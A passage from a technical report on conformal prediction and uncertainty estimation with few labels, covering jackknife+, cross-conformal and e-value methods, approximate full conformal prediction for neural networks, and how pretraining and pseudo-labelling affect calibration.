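Barber and colleagues also prove that neither the jackknife nor the naive interval has any guarantee. Their example for the jackknife is an algorithm that gets worse with more data. The true answer is always 0, and the model predicts 0 at inputs in its training set but predicts the number of training examples everywhere else. With nine examples, each leave-one-out error is 8 and the full model predicts 9 for a new input. The jackknife interval is therefore 9 ± 8, or 1 to 17, which excludes the true answer. Jackknife+ gives 8 ± 8, or 0 to 16, which just contains the true answer.

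The bad case for jackknife+ is more contrived and uses an algorithm that nobody would choose. A fraction of the inputs, just under 2α, are hard, and each training example carries a random sign. The model's predictions on hard inputs are multiplied by the product of all the signs in its training set, so removing one example can reverse them. Coverage is then at most 1 − 2α + 6√(ln n / n). For α = 0.1, this bound is below 90% only with more than about 38,000 labels, though Barber and colleagues say that a more careful construction would improve the constant. The example proves that the theorem's factor of 2 cannot be removed.

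Removing one training example usually changes an ordinary algorithm's predictions only slightly. Suppose that removing an example changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most ν. Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ interval, widened by 2ε at each end, then has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. For a k-nearest-neighbour predictor, removing an example changes the prediction only if it is one of the new case's k nearest neighbours. This happens with probability k/n, so the bound holds with ε = 0 and ν = k/n.

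With one neighbour and 10,000 labels, the stability theorem guarantees 86% coverage for α = 0.1. With fewer than 1,600 labels, it guarantees less than the general guarantee of 80%, so it explains good performance in large samples better than in small ones. For cross-conformal prediction, *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves a coverage guarantee that holds in the limit of large samples, under two mild assumptions.

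### Experiments with jackknife+

Barber and colleagues tested the methods where least squares is known to be unstable. They drew 100 training examples from a linear model, varied the number of predictors from 5 to 200 and measured coverage on 100 new cases against a target of 90%. They averaged the results over 50 trials.

With far fewer predictors than examples, the jackknife and jackknife+ gave nearly identical intervals and coverage near 90%. At 100 predictors, jackknife coverage fell to about 50%, while jackknife+ coverage stayed at about 90% with only slightly wider intervals. From 100 predictors upwards, least squares fits the training data perfectly, so the naive intervals had zero width and zero coverage. The jackknife-minmax's coverage was too high throughout. Split conformal prediction also kept its coverage, but its intervals became very wide when the number of predictors was near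 50, its number of training examples.

They then used three real datasets: crime rates in 1,994 communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts, and the use of medical services by 33,005 people. From each dataset they drew 200 training examples, fitted ridge regression, a random forest and a neural network, and repeated this 20 times. Jackknife+ coverage was very close to 90% in all settings. Intervals were usually narrowest for the jackknife, followed by jackknife+, ten-fold CV+ and split conformal prediction, although split conformal intervals were sometimes as narrow as those of jackknife+.

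These are good results for sample sizes at which splitting the data hurts performance. However, Barber and colleagues report coverage averaged over training sets, so the coverage a user gets from a single training set may differ.

### Coverage from one training set

In split conformal prediction, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a known distribution. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, prove that jackknife+ has no such guarantee without further assumptions. They construct an algorithm for which about a tenth of large training sets produce 90% intervals that miss almost every new case.

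The algorithm gives each input a whole-number code and adds up the codes of its training set, starting again from zero whenever the total passes a fixed limit. If the final total falls in a certain tenth of the range, the leave-one-out errors are mostly small but the predictions for new cases are far too high. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) reports that Bian and Barber showed the same failure in a simulation of linear regression with nearly redundant predictors. As its title says, stability restores a guarantee of training-conditional coverage.

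CV+ has a guarantee for a particular training set, because the errors within one fold are independent once the model for that fold is fixed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m), where m is the number of examples per fold. This bound is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With α = 0.1, 1,000 labels, five folds and 95% confidence, it guarantees coverage of only 58.5%. A split that calibrates on 500 of the same labels has coverage of about 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

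Actual CV+ coverage is probably far higher than the bound, but nobody has proved this in general. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) lists as an open question whether cross-conformal prediction with commonly used scores is valid for a given training set.

### Smaller sets or a full guarantee

Cross-conformal sets often cover more than they need to, so Gasparin and Ramdas shrink them while keeping the 1 − 2α guarantee. Their first variant averages the p-values cumulatively, fold by fold, and keeps a candidate only if every running average exceeds α. This is valid because folds of equal size give exchangeable p-values. Their second variant draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and keeps a candidate if the ordinary average exceeds (2 − U)α.

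Both variants always give sets no larger than those from the version of cross-conformal prediction that keeps a candidate when its average p-value exceeds α. But they make the sets smaller by using up the margin that normally keeps coverage near the target. If all folds give the same p-value, the second variant has a miss rate of 1.5α, or 85% coverage when the user asked for 90%. The result also depends on the order of the folds or on the random draw, so someone could rerun the procedure until they got an interval they liked. These variants suit users whose actual coverage target is 1 − 2α.

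The opposite approach restores the full 1 − α guarantee by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose mean is at most 1 when the candidate is the true answer. An average of e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on one another, so combining folds doesn't weaken the guarantee. Vovk pointed out this advantage in *Cross-conformal e-prediction* (2020). A common e-value, also used in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), is the candidate's score divided by the average of all the scores, including its own. The prediction set leaves out candidates whose average e-value is 1/α or more. For α = 0.1 that threshold is 10, which a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 reaches at most 10% of the time.

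The sets can be very large. With 99 calibration examples per fold and absolute errors as scores, a candidate value must be 11 times the average error away from the prediction before its e-value reaches 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, an ordinary 90% interval extends to only about 2.1 times the average error. Absolute errors are a poor choice of score here, and other scores can do better.

In *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, Vovk (2026) looked for the best number of folds in simulations with 12,000 labels and no inputs. Vovk judged each predictor by the average logarithm of the e-values it gave to false labels. The best number of folds was 3 with 10 classes and 10 with 100 classes. With 2 classes, training on 1 fold out of 20 and calibrating on the other 19 worked best. For ordinary cross-conformal prediction, more folds were always at least as good as fewer.

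Vovk therefore suggests averaging over many random splits, which allows any ratio of training to calibration labels and makes the e-values much more stable. Part of the measured gain may come from the logarithm, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Simulations without inputs reveal little about the best ratio for a large model, which needs far more training data than a table of label frequencies does.

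### Reusing the early-stopping set

Practitioners often already hold out some labels when training a neural network. To prevent overfitting, they save the network at several points during training and keep the version with the lowest loss on the held-out labels. Calibrating on the same labels would make the threshold too low, because that version was chosen partly because it happened to fit them well.

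Liang, Zhou and Sesia solved this in 2023, in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, by including the new case in the choice:

1. For each candidate answer, add the new input and that answer to the held-out set.
2. Choose the saved version with the lowest total loss on the enlarged set.
3. Compute all the scores with that version, and keep the candidate if its score passes the usual conformal test.

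The choice of model version treats the new case and the held-out examples alike, so their scores remain exchangeable and the full 1 − α guarantee holds after a single training run. For classification, the user repeats the steps for each class. For regression with squared loss, the total losses of any two versions cross at most once as the candidate answer varies, so the number line divides into a limited number of intervals, each with one best version. The method still needs one held-out set, but the standard approach needs two. With 1,000 labels, a user could train on 800 instead of 600 and still have 200 for calibration.

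### Learning local thresholds

Intervals that use absolute errors have nearly the same width for every input, even when some inputs are much harder to predict than others. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (Plassier et al., 2025) addresses this by estimating the 90% quantile of the score at each input and adjusting the scores accordingly, for example by dividing by the estimate. Ordinary calibration of the adjusted scores then guarantees 90% coverage on average. If the estimated quantile is £30,000 for flats and £90,000 for villas, and the calibrated threshold is 1.1, the intervals are the prediction plus or minus £33,000 for flats and £99,000 for villas.

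Cross-validation on the training labels can supply the errors on unseen cases that are needed to learn the local quantile. The final threshold should still come from separate labels, because the quantile estimate will overfit the errors it was learned from. The better the estimate, the closer coverage will be to 90% for flats and villas separately, but the estimate is likely to be poor with only a few hundred labels.

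### Choosing a method

The table gives the costs and guarantees for a 90% target.

| Method | Model fits | Guaranteed average coverage | Usual average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | about 90% |
| Calibration on the early-stopping set | 1 | 90% | about 90% |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | none | about 90%, lower if unstable |
| Jackknife+ | n | 80% | about 90% |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | 90% | above 90% |
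| CV+ and cross-conformal | K | slightly under 80% | 90% or a little more |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | B | 80% | about 90% |
| Cross-conformal with e-values | K | 90% | far above 90% with absolute errors |

With thousands of labels and a model that learns quickly, splitting the labels loses little accuracy and has the strongest guarantees, so there is no reason to cross-validate. With a few hundred labels or fewer, jackknife+ is the best default if the model trains in seconds. CV+ with five or ten folds is better if training takes minutes or hours, and the bootstrap version is better if the user wants an ensemble anyway. If there is only time to train once, a network with early stopping can reuse its held-out set, and some other models allow approximate leave-one-out errors or full conformal prediction without retraining.

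A user who needs guaranteed 90% average coverage from few labels can run jackknife+ with α = 0.05. This requires at least 19 labels and, if the errors are normally distributed, makes the intervals about 19% wider than α = 0.1 would. If the guarantee must hold for the specific predictor being deployed, split conformal prediction with a raised threshold is safer, although it requires holding out some labels from training.

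## Calibrating on the training labels without retraining

Cross-validation needs between five and n model fits, which is too many for a network that takes a week to train. Sometimes we can avoid the extra fits by using one trained model to calculate what a refit would have predicted. The calculation is exact for ridge regression and approximate for neural networks.

### Full conformal prediction

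Full conformal prediction uses every label for both fitting and calibration. For a new input x and a candidate answer y, it works as follows:

1. Add the pair (x, y) to the n labelled examples and fit the model on all n + 1.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of every example under this model, including the added one.
3. Keep y if (1 + number of labelled examples whose score is at least that of y) / (n + 1) > α.

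When y is the true answer, the fitting procedure treats all n + 1 cases alike, provided the fit doesn't depend on their order. The ranking argument for split conformal prediction then applies, so coverage is at least 1 − α.

Suppose nine flats in a block sold for £270,000, £280,000, £290,000, £290,000, £300,000, £310,000, £310,000, £320,000 and £330,000, and the model predicts the average price, £300,000. With α = 0.1, the method rejects a candidate price only if its error is the largest of the ten. Adding a candidate of £350,000 raises the average to £305,000. The candidate's error is then £45,000 and the largest other error is £35,000, so the method rejects it. The method keeps every price from £262,500 to £337,500. The training errors alone, which reach £30,000, would have given £270,000 to £330,000.

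Each refit includes the new input in its training data, so the refits for one flat can't be reused for the next. A numerical answer also has infinitely many candidates, so in practice people try a grid of values. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, ran the method on a small network with 500 training examples, 100 new inputs and 50 candidates per input. The 5,000 refits took about 5,000 times as long as their one-fit approximation.

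### Exact updates in ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty δ on the squared size of the coefficients. We can compute its refits using a quantity called leverage, h = xᵀH⁻¹x, where H = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ + δI. A training example's leverage is how much the model's prediction for that example rises when its label rises by one unit. Averaging the prices of nine flats is the simplest case of linear regression, with no penalty and a leverage of 1/9 for each flat.

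If the current model predicts f for a new input x with leverage h, the error on the new case after refitting with candidate label y is exactly (y − f)/(1 + h). The error on training example i falls by hᵢ(y − f)/(1 + h), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹x measures how strongly xᵢ and x affect each other's predictions. In the block of flats example, the new error is 0.9(y − f) and every other error falls by 0.1(y − f).

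Before taking absolute values, all the errors are therefore linear functions of y. The new case's rank can change only at values of y where its absolute error equals that of a training example, and each training example gives at most two such values. Sorting these values gives the exact prediction set without searching a grid of y values.

The same algebra gives leave-one-out errors. If a training example has error R and leverage h, the model fitted without it would have error R/(1 − h) on that example. For the £270,000 flat this is £30,000/(8/9) = £33,750, which is the difference between its price and the £303,750 average of the other eight. In the earlier regression with 20 predictors and 100 labels, the average leverage is 0.2. Dividing the errors by about 0.8 raises their average square from 0.80 to about 1.25, the average squared error for new cases. Jackknife+ therefore needs only one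 fit here instead of n.

Full conformal prediction can use R, R/(1 − h) or a compromise, the studentised error R/√(1 − h), as its score, as long as h is computed from the data with the new case included. In ordinary regression, a training error has 1 − h times the variance of the noise, so dividing by √(1 − h) puts all the errors on the same scale.

### When the refit makes sets larger

The factor 1/(1 + h) also shows a weakness of full conformal prediction. At an input far from the training data, h can be large, and the refitted model then moves close to any candidate label it is given. With h = 4, the refit removes four fifths of the candidate's error. Many wrong candidates then pass the test, which makes the prediction set wide. A wide set is appropriate for an unfamiliar input, but the extra width can outweigh the benefit of training on more labels.

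Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, fine-tuned a pretrained model on the calibration labels and each candidate label. In classification on images and on a graph of linked documents, full conformal sets were larger than split conformal ones when there were few calibration labels or many input features. The gap shrank as they added labels or removed features, and eventually the full conformal sets became smaller than the split ones.

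They call the rise in a label's probability after training on it the model's formability. They prove that, under Bayesian training, this rise equals the variance of the label's probability across plausible models divided by the mean probability. Suppose two equally plausible models give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. Observing the label once makes the first model nine times as plausible as the second, which raises the average by 0.32 to 0.82. If both models had given 0.5, the average would have stayed at 0.5, because formability measures lack of knowledge and ignores noise.

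### From ridge regression to neural networks

A neural network has no exact update, but close to its trained weights it behaves almost like a linear model. The inputs of that linear model are the gradients φ, which record how much the network's output changes when each weight changes slightly. Tailor and colleagues put φ in place of x in the ridge formulas and call the method ACP-GN, for approximate full conformal prediction with Gauss-Newton influence:

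1. Train the network once on all the labels, with squared error and a penalty on the weights.
2. Compute φ for every training example and form H = Σφᵢφᵢᵀ + δI.
3. For a new input, compute the prediction, the gradient and the leverage φᵀH⁻¹φ.
4. Write every studentised error as a straight-line function of y, sort the changepoints and read off the interval.

The formula comes from adding the new case to the training loss and taking one Newton step, a standard optimisation step that uses both slope and curvature. The slope of the old loss is zero at the trained weights, so only the slope of the new case's loss moves them. The "Gauss-Newton" approximation simplifies the curvature by leaving out the network's second derivatives.

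An older shortcut uses influence functions, which measure how fast the trained parameters change as one example's weight in the loss changes. Abad, Bhatt and colleagues applied them to classification in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (2022). They proved that the approximation approaches full conformal prediction as the training set grows. With 1,000 training examples, their p-values were within 0.001 of the exact ones.

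Influence functions are less accurate than Newton steps for influential examples. In linear regression, for an example with residual R and leverage h, an influence function estimates the leave-one-out error as R(1 + h), while the Newton step gives the exact value, R/(1 − h). When h = 0.1, the influence function gives 1.10R and the exact value is 1.11R, but when h = 0.5, they are 1.5R and 2R.

The method of Abad and colleagues also needs a grid of candidates when the answer is a number. Tailor and colleagues adapted it with 200 candidates, and neither it nor their own method, ACP-GN, gave consistently narrower intervals. On the small network with 500 examples, 90% intervals averaged 0.451 in width for exact full conformal prediction, 0.532 for the influence-function version, 0.581 for ACP-GN and 0.623 for split conformal prediction. The exact method's intervals were narrower partly because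 they covered only 87.0% of cases, perhaps because its grid of 50 candidates was coarse.

### Results with ACP-GN

Tailor and colleagues tested ACP-GN on twelve regression datasets. They used 90% of each dataset for training, and split conformal prediction had to set aside half of that for calibration. The table gives average interval widths for a 90% coverage target, with actual coverage in brackets. The Laplace column shows results for the standard Laplace approximation, which builds its intervals from the same matrix H but does not calibrate them.

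| Dataset | Examples | ACP-GN | Split conformal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 1.594 (87.4%) | 2.553 (89.6%) | 1.690 (88.7%) |
| Boston | 506 | 9.182 (90.6%) | 10.635 (89.6%) | 9.398 (91.2%) |
| Energy | 768 | 1.462 (88.3%) | 1.942 (89.4%) | 1.502 (89.0%) |
| Protein | 45,730 | 10.243 (87.5%) | 13.041 (89.8%) | 9.385 (85.4%) |
| Facebook 2 | 81,311 | 18.396 (90.5%) | 16.387 (90.0%) | 66.088 (97.5%) |

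The yacht intervals are 38% narrower than those of split conformal prediction, partly because they miss more cases. Coverage was 2.6 points below the target, several times the standard error over repeated runs (0.6 points), although this is acceptable under Tailor and colleagues' criterion for small test sets. The comparison is fairer for the 99% intervals, where ACP-GN covered 99.0% of cases with intervals 31% narrower than those of split conformal prediction, while Laplace covered only 93.9%.

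Holding out half the labels also puts split conformal prediction at a disadvantage. With only a quarter held out, its average interval width fell to 2.306 on the yacht data and 10.086 on Boston, which reduces ACP-GN's advantage to 31% and 9%. The comparison leaves out jackknife+ and CV+. Ten-fold CV+ would have been computationally feasible on the small datasets, where the networks had one hidden layer of 50 units. It remains unclear whether ACP-GN improves on CV+.

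With tens of thousands of labels, there is little reason to use ACP-GN. Splitting the protein data still leaves about 20,000 labels for training, and split conformal prediction had nearly exact coverage, while ACP-GN's coverage fell to 87.5%. On the Facebook data, ACP-GN's intervals were also wider.

An experiment with photographs of cats and dogs shows how much setting aside training images for calibration can hurt a larger network. The network had to draw a box around the animal's face, and the dataset had 3,686 images. The localisation error is the share of images in which the predicted and true boxes overlap by less than half of the area they cover together. It was 20.1% when the network trained on all the training images, 27.5% when a quarter of them were used for calibration instead, and 37.0% when half were.

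At the 90% target, ACP-GN's regions had about half the average volume of split conformal prediction's, with coverage of 94.1% against 91.8%. The volume is the product of four interval widths, one per box coordinate, so half the volume means intervals only about 15% narrower.

### Why the guarantee is lost

ACP-GN fits the network to the training examples over thousands of optimisation steps but accounts for the new case with one approximate step. The errors on the new case and the training examples are therefore no longer exchangeable, and the ranking argument fails. The step also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue in practice. Tailor and colleagues expect existing error bounds for Newton steps to extend to their method but do not prove this.

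They offer a variant with a guarantee, called "split + refine":

1. Train the network on one part of the labels and fix the gradients φ at the resulting weights.
2. Replace the network by its linear approximation, which is a ridge regression on φ.
3. Run exact full conformal prediction for that regression on the other part of the labels.

The second part never influences φ, and the ridge update is exact, so the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable again. The calibration labels also help fit the final model, unlike in ordinary split conformal prediction.

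The drawback of split + refine is that the network trains on fewer labels and the ridge regression learns only from the calibration labels. Coverage on the protein data returned to 89.8%, with intervals 3% narrower than those of ordinary split conformal prediction. On the yacht data, the average width was 1.993, between the widths for ACP-GN and split conformal prediction. On Boston, it was 13.103, 23% wider than with split conformal prediction, and it rose to 17.372 when only a quarter of the training labels were available for the refit. For the boxes around animals' faces, however, split + refine gave the smallest regions of all the methods, with 91.3% coverage.

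A simpler method that also keeps the guarantee is to divide each error in split conformal prediction by √(1 + h), where h is the leverage computed from the training part only. The intervals then widen for unfamiliar inputs, but their average width fell from 2.553 to 2.270 on the yacht data and from 13.041 to 12.426 on the protein data, at the same coverage.

For some models, we can approximate full conformal prediction without losing coverage. If every approximate error is within a known margin of the exact one, we can keep every candidate that might pass the exact test. The resulting region contains the full conformal set, so it covers at least as often. *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026) does this for kernel methods with a penalty, using one trained model, and bounds how much larger the region can be. The results do not cover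 neural networks, for which comparable margins are hard to prove.

### Approximate leave-one-out models

The same shortcuts can speed up jackknife+. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) did this for neural networks before ACP-GN existed. It computes the jackknife+ interval from estimates of the n leave-one-out networks instead of training each one. The estimates start from the influence function and add higher-order corrections. In linear regression, the series for the leave-one-out error is R(1 + h + h² + …), which sums to the exact value, R/(1 − h).

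Alaa and van der Schaar found two terms accurate enough in practice. For an example with a leverage of 0.5, two terms give 1.75R instead of the exact 2R. Alaa and van der Schaar name scalability as a key limitation, because the amount of computation grows at least in proportion to both the number of training examples and the number of weights.

*Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Cong and Liu, 2026) uses the Newton step instead and proves that the resulting intervals converge to the exact ones. The approximate versions of jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax keep the coverage guarantees of the originals, minus a term that vanishes as the numbers of examples and predictors grow in proportion. The proof requires a convex loss, a model that depends on a linear combination of the inputs, and normally distributed inputs, so it does not apply to neural networks.

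On the concrete strength data, with 824 training examples, the shortcut reduced the time for jackknife+ from 1.73 to 0.065 seconds. Both versions had an average interval length of 37.09 and coverage of 96.6%. This was an easy test because the loss was squared error and the penalty was small and close to ridge, which made the formula nearly exact. Refitting the linear model 824 times already took under two seconds, so the speedup matters mainly for larger problems or repeated analyses.

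Cong and Liu also prove that, in an idealised linear model, the intervals from full conformal prediction, jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax become the same in large samples. In that setting, speeding up jackknife+ instead of full conformal prediction does not make the intervals worse.

### Refitting on the model's own prediction

The self-supervised Laplace approximation also adds the new input to the training data, but it tries only one answer. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

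1. Fit the model on all n training labels.
2. Predict the answer for the new input and treat this prediction as a label (a pseudo-label).
3. Refit on the n true labels and the one pseudo-label.
4. Build a probability distribution for the answer from the changes in the likelihood, the prior and the curvature of the loss.

The method uses no held-out labels, and its only unlabelled input is the one it is predicting. Unlike full conformal prediction, it doesn't rank the new case's error against errors on true labels, so it can't correct for wrong model assumptions. It has no coverage guarantee. A faster version, ASSLA, keeps the original weights instead of refitting the model.

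Rodemann and colleagues compared both versions with the standard Laplace approximation on eight real datasets. The standard method's intervals were usually far too wide. On real estate prices, its 50% intervals covered 87% of cases, against 80% for the refitting version and 51% for ASSLA. Both new methods did badly on data about liver disorders, where the 95% intervals covered 74% of cases for the refitting version and 49% for ASSLA, against 91% for standard Laplace. On simulated data with varying noise, ASSLA's 95% intervals covered only 76%.

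Linear regression with known noise suggests one reason the intervals are narrow. Refitting on the model's own prediction does not move the weights, because the added error is zero. The curvature term is the same for every possible answer, so it cancels when the distribution is scaled to add up to 1. The distribution's width then reflects only the noise and omits uncertainty about the weights. This omission matters little with many labels, but this report is about settings with few.

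The refitting version also needs a new fit for every new input. Rodemann and colleagues restricted it to datasets with fewer than 500 observations and drew subsamples of 50 from the larger ones.

### Limits for large networks

ACP-GN avoids retraining but has to invert H, which has one row and one column for every weight. The inversion time grows with the cube of the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries and needs about four terabytes of storage. Each prediction also requires a calculation for every training example, so the user has to keep the training data or their gradients after deployment.

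Tailor and colleagues tried two approximations of H. One, KFAC, treats each layer separately and stores two small matrices for it. The other applies the method only to the last layer and treats the rest of the network as fixed. Both save much memory, but they can leave out much of the network's ability to adapt to a label. On the protein data, with a 90% target, ACP-GN's coverage fell to 86.0% with KFAC and 82.6% with the last-layer version. On the bike rental data, the last-layer version covered 81.7%.

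Split + refine corrects the coverage of the last-layer version because a last layer with fixed inputs is a linear model, so its ridge update is exact. Coverage returned to 89.8% on the protein data and 90.1% on the bike data. With KFAC the update is not exact, and split + refine covered only 88.4% on the protein data.

For a large network, the last-layer version of split + refine is therefore the safest of these methods, although it doesn't train the whole network on every label, which was the original aim. Compared with ordinary split conformal prediction, the last-layer version made intervals only 2% narrower on the bike data and 3% narrower on the protein data, but it reduced the volume of the regions by 60% in the box experiment.

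## Training the model on unlabelled data

Two hundred labelled scans are too few to train a good image classifier, however efficiently we reuse them, and a poor classifier needs large prediction sets to reach 90% coverage. If a hospital also has a million unlabelled scans from the same patient population, training on them usually makes the classifier more accurate, but the effect on its confidence depends on how the scans are used. With pretraining, the model still learns its final probabilities from true labels, whereas pseudo-labelling trains the model on its own guesses, which tends to make it overconfident.

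### Self-supervised pretraining

Self-supervised training uses a task whose answers come from the inputs. For example, a program rotates each image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and the network has to predict the angle, which requires some ability to recognise shapes. The encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, can then be reused for diagnosis, so only a small final part, the head, has to learn from true labels.

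Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added the rotation task to ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.5% on clean images and from 72.3% to 76.9% on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. Every training image had a class label and they added no new images, so the gain came from using the same data for a second task.

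The "uncertainty" in their title is a warning score for unfamiliar images. It combines the class probabilities with how badly the network predicts the rotations. They measured the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one, which is 50% for a useless score. Averaged over eight kinds of unfamiliar image, this chance rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. The largest gain was for images of textures, from 87.9% to 97.4%. For photographs of other kinds of object, which were the hardest to flag, it rose only from 87.2% to 90.9%.

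In a harder test, the network was trained on images of only one class and had to flag images from the other nine. The self-supervised version scored 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a supervised detector trained on a large collection of outliers.

These are good results for warning scores, but they don't show whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. In *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022) observed that work on self-supervision often did not evaluate the model's uncertainty, and proposed measuring expected calibration error (ECE) as well as accuracy.

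### Priors learned from unlabelled data

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over its weights, and updates it with labelled data. Unlabelled images cannot update the prior directly, because the network only describes how labels depend on images. An image without a label is therefore equally compatible with all weights.

Sharma, Rainforth and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Unlabelled Data into Bayesian Neural Networks*, get around this by inventing labels:

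1. Draw a batch of unlabelled images and make two altered copies of each, by cropping, flipping or changing the colours.
2. Give both copies of the first image the label 1, both copies of the second the label 2, and so on.
3. Train the encoder to predict these labels, with a new batch at every step.
4. Fix the encoder, train a head on the true labels, and put a Laplace approximation around the head's weights.

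Before it is trained on any true labels, the resulting model gives similar images a higher probability of sharing a class than dissimilar ones. Sharma and colleagues checked this with three pairs of images: two copies of one image, two images of the same class, and two of different classes. The model should give the first pair the highest probability of sharing a label and the last pair the lowest. The learned prior got this order right 68% of the time, compared with 26% for a standard prior and 17% for guessing.

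The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by ECE. The last column shows a variant that also uses the true labels while training the encoder.

| Labels | Single network | Laplace, no pretraining | Ensemble of five | Pretrained, Laplace head | Pretrained jointly with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.6%, 65.9% | 14.9%, 2.7% | 19.0%, 35.3% | 66.3%, 1.7% | 68.3%, 1.9% |
| 500 | 31.2%, 30.0% | 32.4%, 3.2% | 39.2%, 10.6% | 84.8%, 1.5% | 86.2%, 2.6% |
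| 5,000 | 56.5%, 21.0% | 53.4%, 4.5% | 72.1%, 3.8% | 87.7%, 1.1% | 88.6%, 2.1% |
| 50,000 | 83.4%, 8.4% | 85.7%, 1.5% | 91.8%, 3.7% | 88.6%, 0.8% | 91.7%, 1.2% |

With 50 labels, the Laplace approximation without pretraining is nearly as well calibrated as the pretrained model, but its accuracy is close to the 10% expected from random guessing. So pretraining mainly improves accuracy. The calibration comes largely from the head. When Sharma and colleagues kept a pretrained encoder but replaced the Laplace head with a single best set of weights, accuracy was similar and calibration was clearly worse. Using the true labels in pretraining raised accuracy further but usually made ECE worse, which surprised them.

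There are two reasons for caution about the 1.7%. First, Sharma and colleagues tuned the width of the head's prior on a validation set of 1,000 labelled images, so the model in the first row used many more than 50 labels. Second, the pretrained model's ECE was 11.6% with 50 labels on CIFAR-100, where at least half of the 100 classes had no labelled example.

### Which inputs the model is unsure about

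Pretraining also changes which inputs a model is uncertain about. An encoder trained on unlabelled scans gives two almost identical scans similar representations, so labelling one removes most of the uncertainty about the other. A network trained only on labelled scans may treat the two as unrelated and remain uncertain about the second. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) argue in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* that such a network then wastes labels on information already in the unlabelled data.

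They also show that the usual division of uncertainty into noise and lack of knowledge can be unreliable. They trained networks to read handwritten digits from 10 labels and again from 10,000. With 10 labels, ensembles, dropout and a third common method attributed much of the uncertainty to noise, which more data should not reduce. With 10,000 labels, much of that uncertainty was gone.

Their own method fixes a pretrained encoder and treats only the head's weights as uncertain. It then repeatedly chooses the next input to label. Two rules for choosing, BALD and EPIG, gave quite different results. BALD picks the input whose label would reveal most about the weights, while EPIG picks the one whose label would reveal most about the predictions the user cares about. For example, if a pool of chest scans also contains some knee scans, labelling a knee scan may reveal a lot about weights that never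 affect a chest diagnosis, so BALD would choose it but EPIG would not.

With pretrained encoders, EPIG reliably beat labelling examples chosen at random, but BALD did not. On the digits, BALD was convincingly better than random for only two of four combinations of encoder and head. The fixed encoder cut the time for one round of labelling on CIFAR-10 from 42 minutes to 29 seconds.

Labels chosen this way are not a random sample, so they are not exchangeable with new cases. A hospital that uses EPIG still needs a separate, randomly chosen set of labels for calibration.

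### How pseudo-labels breed overconfidence

Pseudo-labelling uses the model itself to label the unlabelled pool. In the version that Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *You can't handle the (dirty) truth*, take as standard, the loop is:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled input its most probable class, the pseudo-label.
3. Select the pseudo-labels that pass a test, usually a minimum probability.
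4. Add them to the training set, train a new model and return to step 2.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can become overconfident after one round of pseudo-labelling. Suppose 1,000 unlabelled scans look alike, and 90% of patients with such scans are ill. The training set has ten such scans with labels, nine ill and one healthy, so the model correctly outputs 0.9. If the threshold is 0.9, all 1,000 scans enter the training set labelled ill. The new model is trained on 1,010 of these scans, 1,009 of them labelled ill, and outputs 0.999. Its accuracy on these scans is still 90%, but its calibration error on them has gone from zero to about 0.1.

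Selection makes this worse when labels are few. If only half of such patients were ill, ten labelled scans would still include nine or more ill ones about 1% of the time. If a model distinguishes hundreds of kinds of scan, a few kinds will probably have labels this misleading, and the threshold selects them. The next model then assigns almost full confidence to a diagnosis that is right only half the time. The standard loop doesn't change a pseudo-label once it is in the training set, so later rounds don't correct the error.

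Keeping the probability 0.9 as the target, instead of rounding it up to "ill", would avoid the first problem. But the new model would learn nothing from these 1,000 scans that the old one had not already learned. Pseudo-labels help when they extend a label from familiar inputs to less familiar ones nearby, and the cluster assumption has to hold there.

Consistency training alters an unlabelled image and trains the network to give the altered copy the same answer as the original. FixMatch, a widely used method, combines this with pseudo-labels and a confidence threshold. If the original answer is wrong, the network learns to repeat the mistake on all the altered copies. Agreement between copies is then no longer useful evidence that an answer is right, because the network has been trained to produce it.

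### Thresholds and filters

Choosing the confidence threshold with held-out labels limits the overconfidence that wrong pseudo-labels cause. If the model is calibrated and the threshold is t, then on average at most a fraction 1 − t of the selected pseudo-labels are wrong. A new model that is certain about all of them is therefore overconfident by at most 1 − t, or one percentage point for t = 0.99. However, a high threshold admits mostly inputs that the original model could already classify.

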